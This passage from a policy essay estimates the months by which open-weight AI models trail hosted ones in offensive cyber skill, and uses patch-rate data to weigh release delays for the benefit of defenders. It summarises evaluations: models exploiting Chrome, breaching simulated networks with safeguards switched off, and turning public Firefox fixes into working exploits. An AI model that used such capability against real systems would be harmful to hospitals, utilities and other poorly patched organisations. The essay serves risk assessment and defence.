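| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag has probably shortened. AISI's estimates may be slightly too long because it did not try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models.

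Single tests can suggest a much shorter lag. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of exploits against Google Chrome's software, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Only about four months separated the two models, but the best hosted models had improved by then. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading American models fully succeeded on an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 fully succeeded on none. Kimi K3 did finish the 32-step network once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. One success in ten may be enough for criminals, so an open-weight model could be useful to them long before it matches the best hosted ones.

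For some practical tasks, the gap may also be smaller than these dates imply. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED article, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent.

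The next skill to spread will be more serious. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a harder simulated network, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one with the same ability would appear between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's release in September. AISI's figures don't predict this, because the lag may change again.

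### What four to seven months would buy

Defenders can use the time to install patches, and recent data show how fast they do it. CyberScoop reports from Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before. If half of the remaining flaws disappear every 43 days, the share still open after a given time is

share open = ½^(days ÷ 43)

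This leaves 14 per cent open after 120 days (about four months) and 3 per cent after 210 days (about seven months). On these assumptions, a rule that lengthened the lag from four months to seven would allow time to close most of that 14 per cent.

The assumptions are too generous. In 2025, the more than 13,000 organisations in the same study completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with half of all flaws disappearing in 43 days, so the 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing.

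The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, counted each flaw on each machine separately. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35 per cent of these cases were still open after 28 days. That share then fell more slowly and levelled off at about 9 per cent, or roughly 47 million cases with no prospect of being fixed soon. Suppose that 9 per cent are never fixed and the rest are fixed at the steady rate implied by the 28-day figure.

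| Assumption | Open after 120 days | Open after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining flaws fixed every 43 days | 14% | 3% |
| 35% open after 28 days, 9% never fixed | 9.4% | 9.0% |

In the second case, the extra three months achieve almost nothing. Qualys sells software for managing these repairs, so it benefits if customers think their present methods are failing. But a group of machines that nobody repairs is what one would expect from the way many organisations work.

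Hospitals and utilities are likely to have more than their share of such machines, because they can't easily stop their equipment to patch it. A hospital may also need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner, and some equipment is too old for its maker to still produce patches. These organisations also have few security staff, and those without a scanning service wouldn't appear in data like Qualys's.

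The figures also predate the 2026 models. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). By then, software flaws had already overtaken stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. In Abbasi's data, the number of known exploited flaws across all machines had grown almost eightfold in four years. Defenders' use of AI to search for flaws will add to that number.

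### Flaws that nobody has found yet

The calculation starts when a patch is ready. If nobody has discovered the flaw yet, somebody must also find it and the vendor must write the patch within the same head start.

Suppose defenders need 60 days to find a flaw and the vendor needs another 45 to publish a patch. If a capable open-weight model arrives after a lag of 120 days, only 15 days remain to install the patch, and at the 43-day rate 79 per cent of the affected organisations would still be exposed when the model arrived. With a lag of 210 days, 105 days remain and the share falls to 18 per cent. The 60 and 45 days are invented, but the example shows why three more months can help much more against undiscovered flaws than against old ones that nobody repairs.

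This also affects which kind of rule to choose. A ban on developing the model would give everyone more time to install existing patches, but defenders would not have the new model to search for unknown flaws. A limit on release, combined with early access for defenders, would give defenders both the time and the model. Anthropic's partners found the 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview under this kind of arrangement.

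It is harder to say how many of those flaws defenders would have found anyway. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large companies in Anthropic's programme. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 per cent more than expected from a comparison with 26 large companies outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer. However, Anthropic chose the participants, and the study did not count how many flaws were fixed.

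A published patch can also help attackers in the days before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases with about $1,000 of computing. Vendors who find flaws during a head start therefore need to deliver the fixes before it ends, or at least stop publishing them days before users can install them.

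Little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, but that can't show how much the head start mattered, because defenders had already spent four months fixing flaws with a comparable model. Some people doubt that it mattered much. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, pointed to that quiet period. He had argued that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime but not transformed the danger, and he is right that a working exploit is only one step in a successful attack. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", then strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert still largely holds his view, but he admits to being nervous about it.

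The British government's advice shows roughly how much faster defenders would need to be. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

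Few hospitals or small utilities could patch their machines within hours, even if these models spread more slowly. A delay would give them time to disconnect or replace the machines they can't patch. That takes money and staff, so a rule that delays the spread would help them most if governments paid for the work while the delay lasted.
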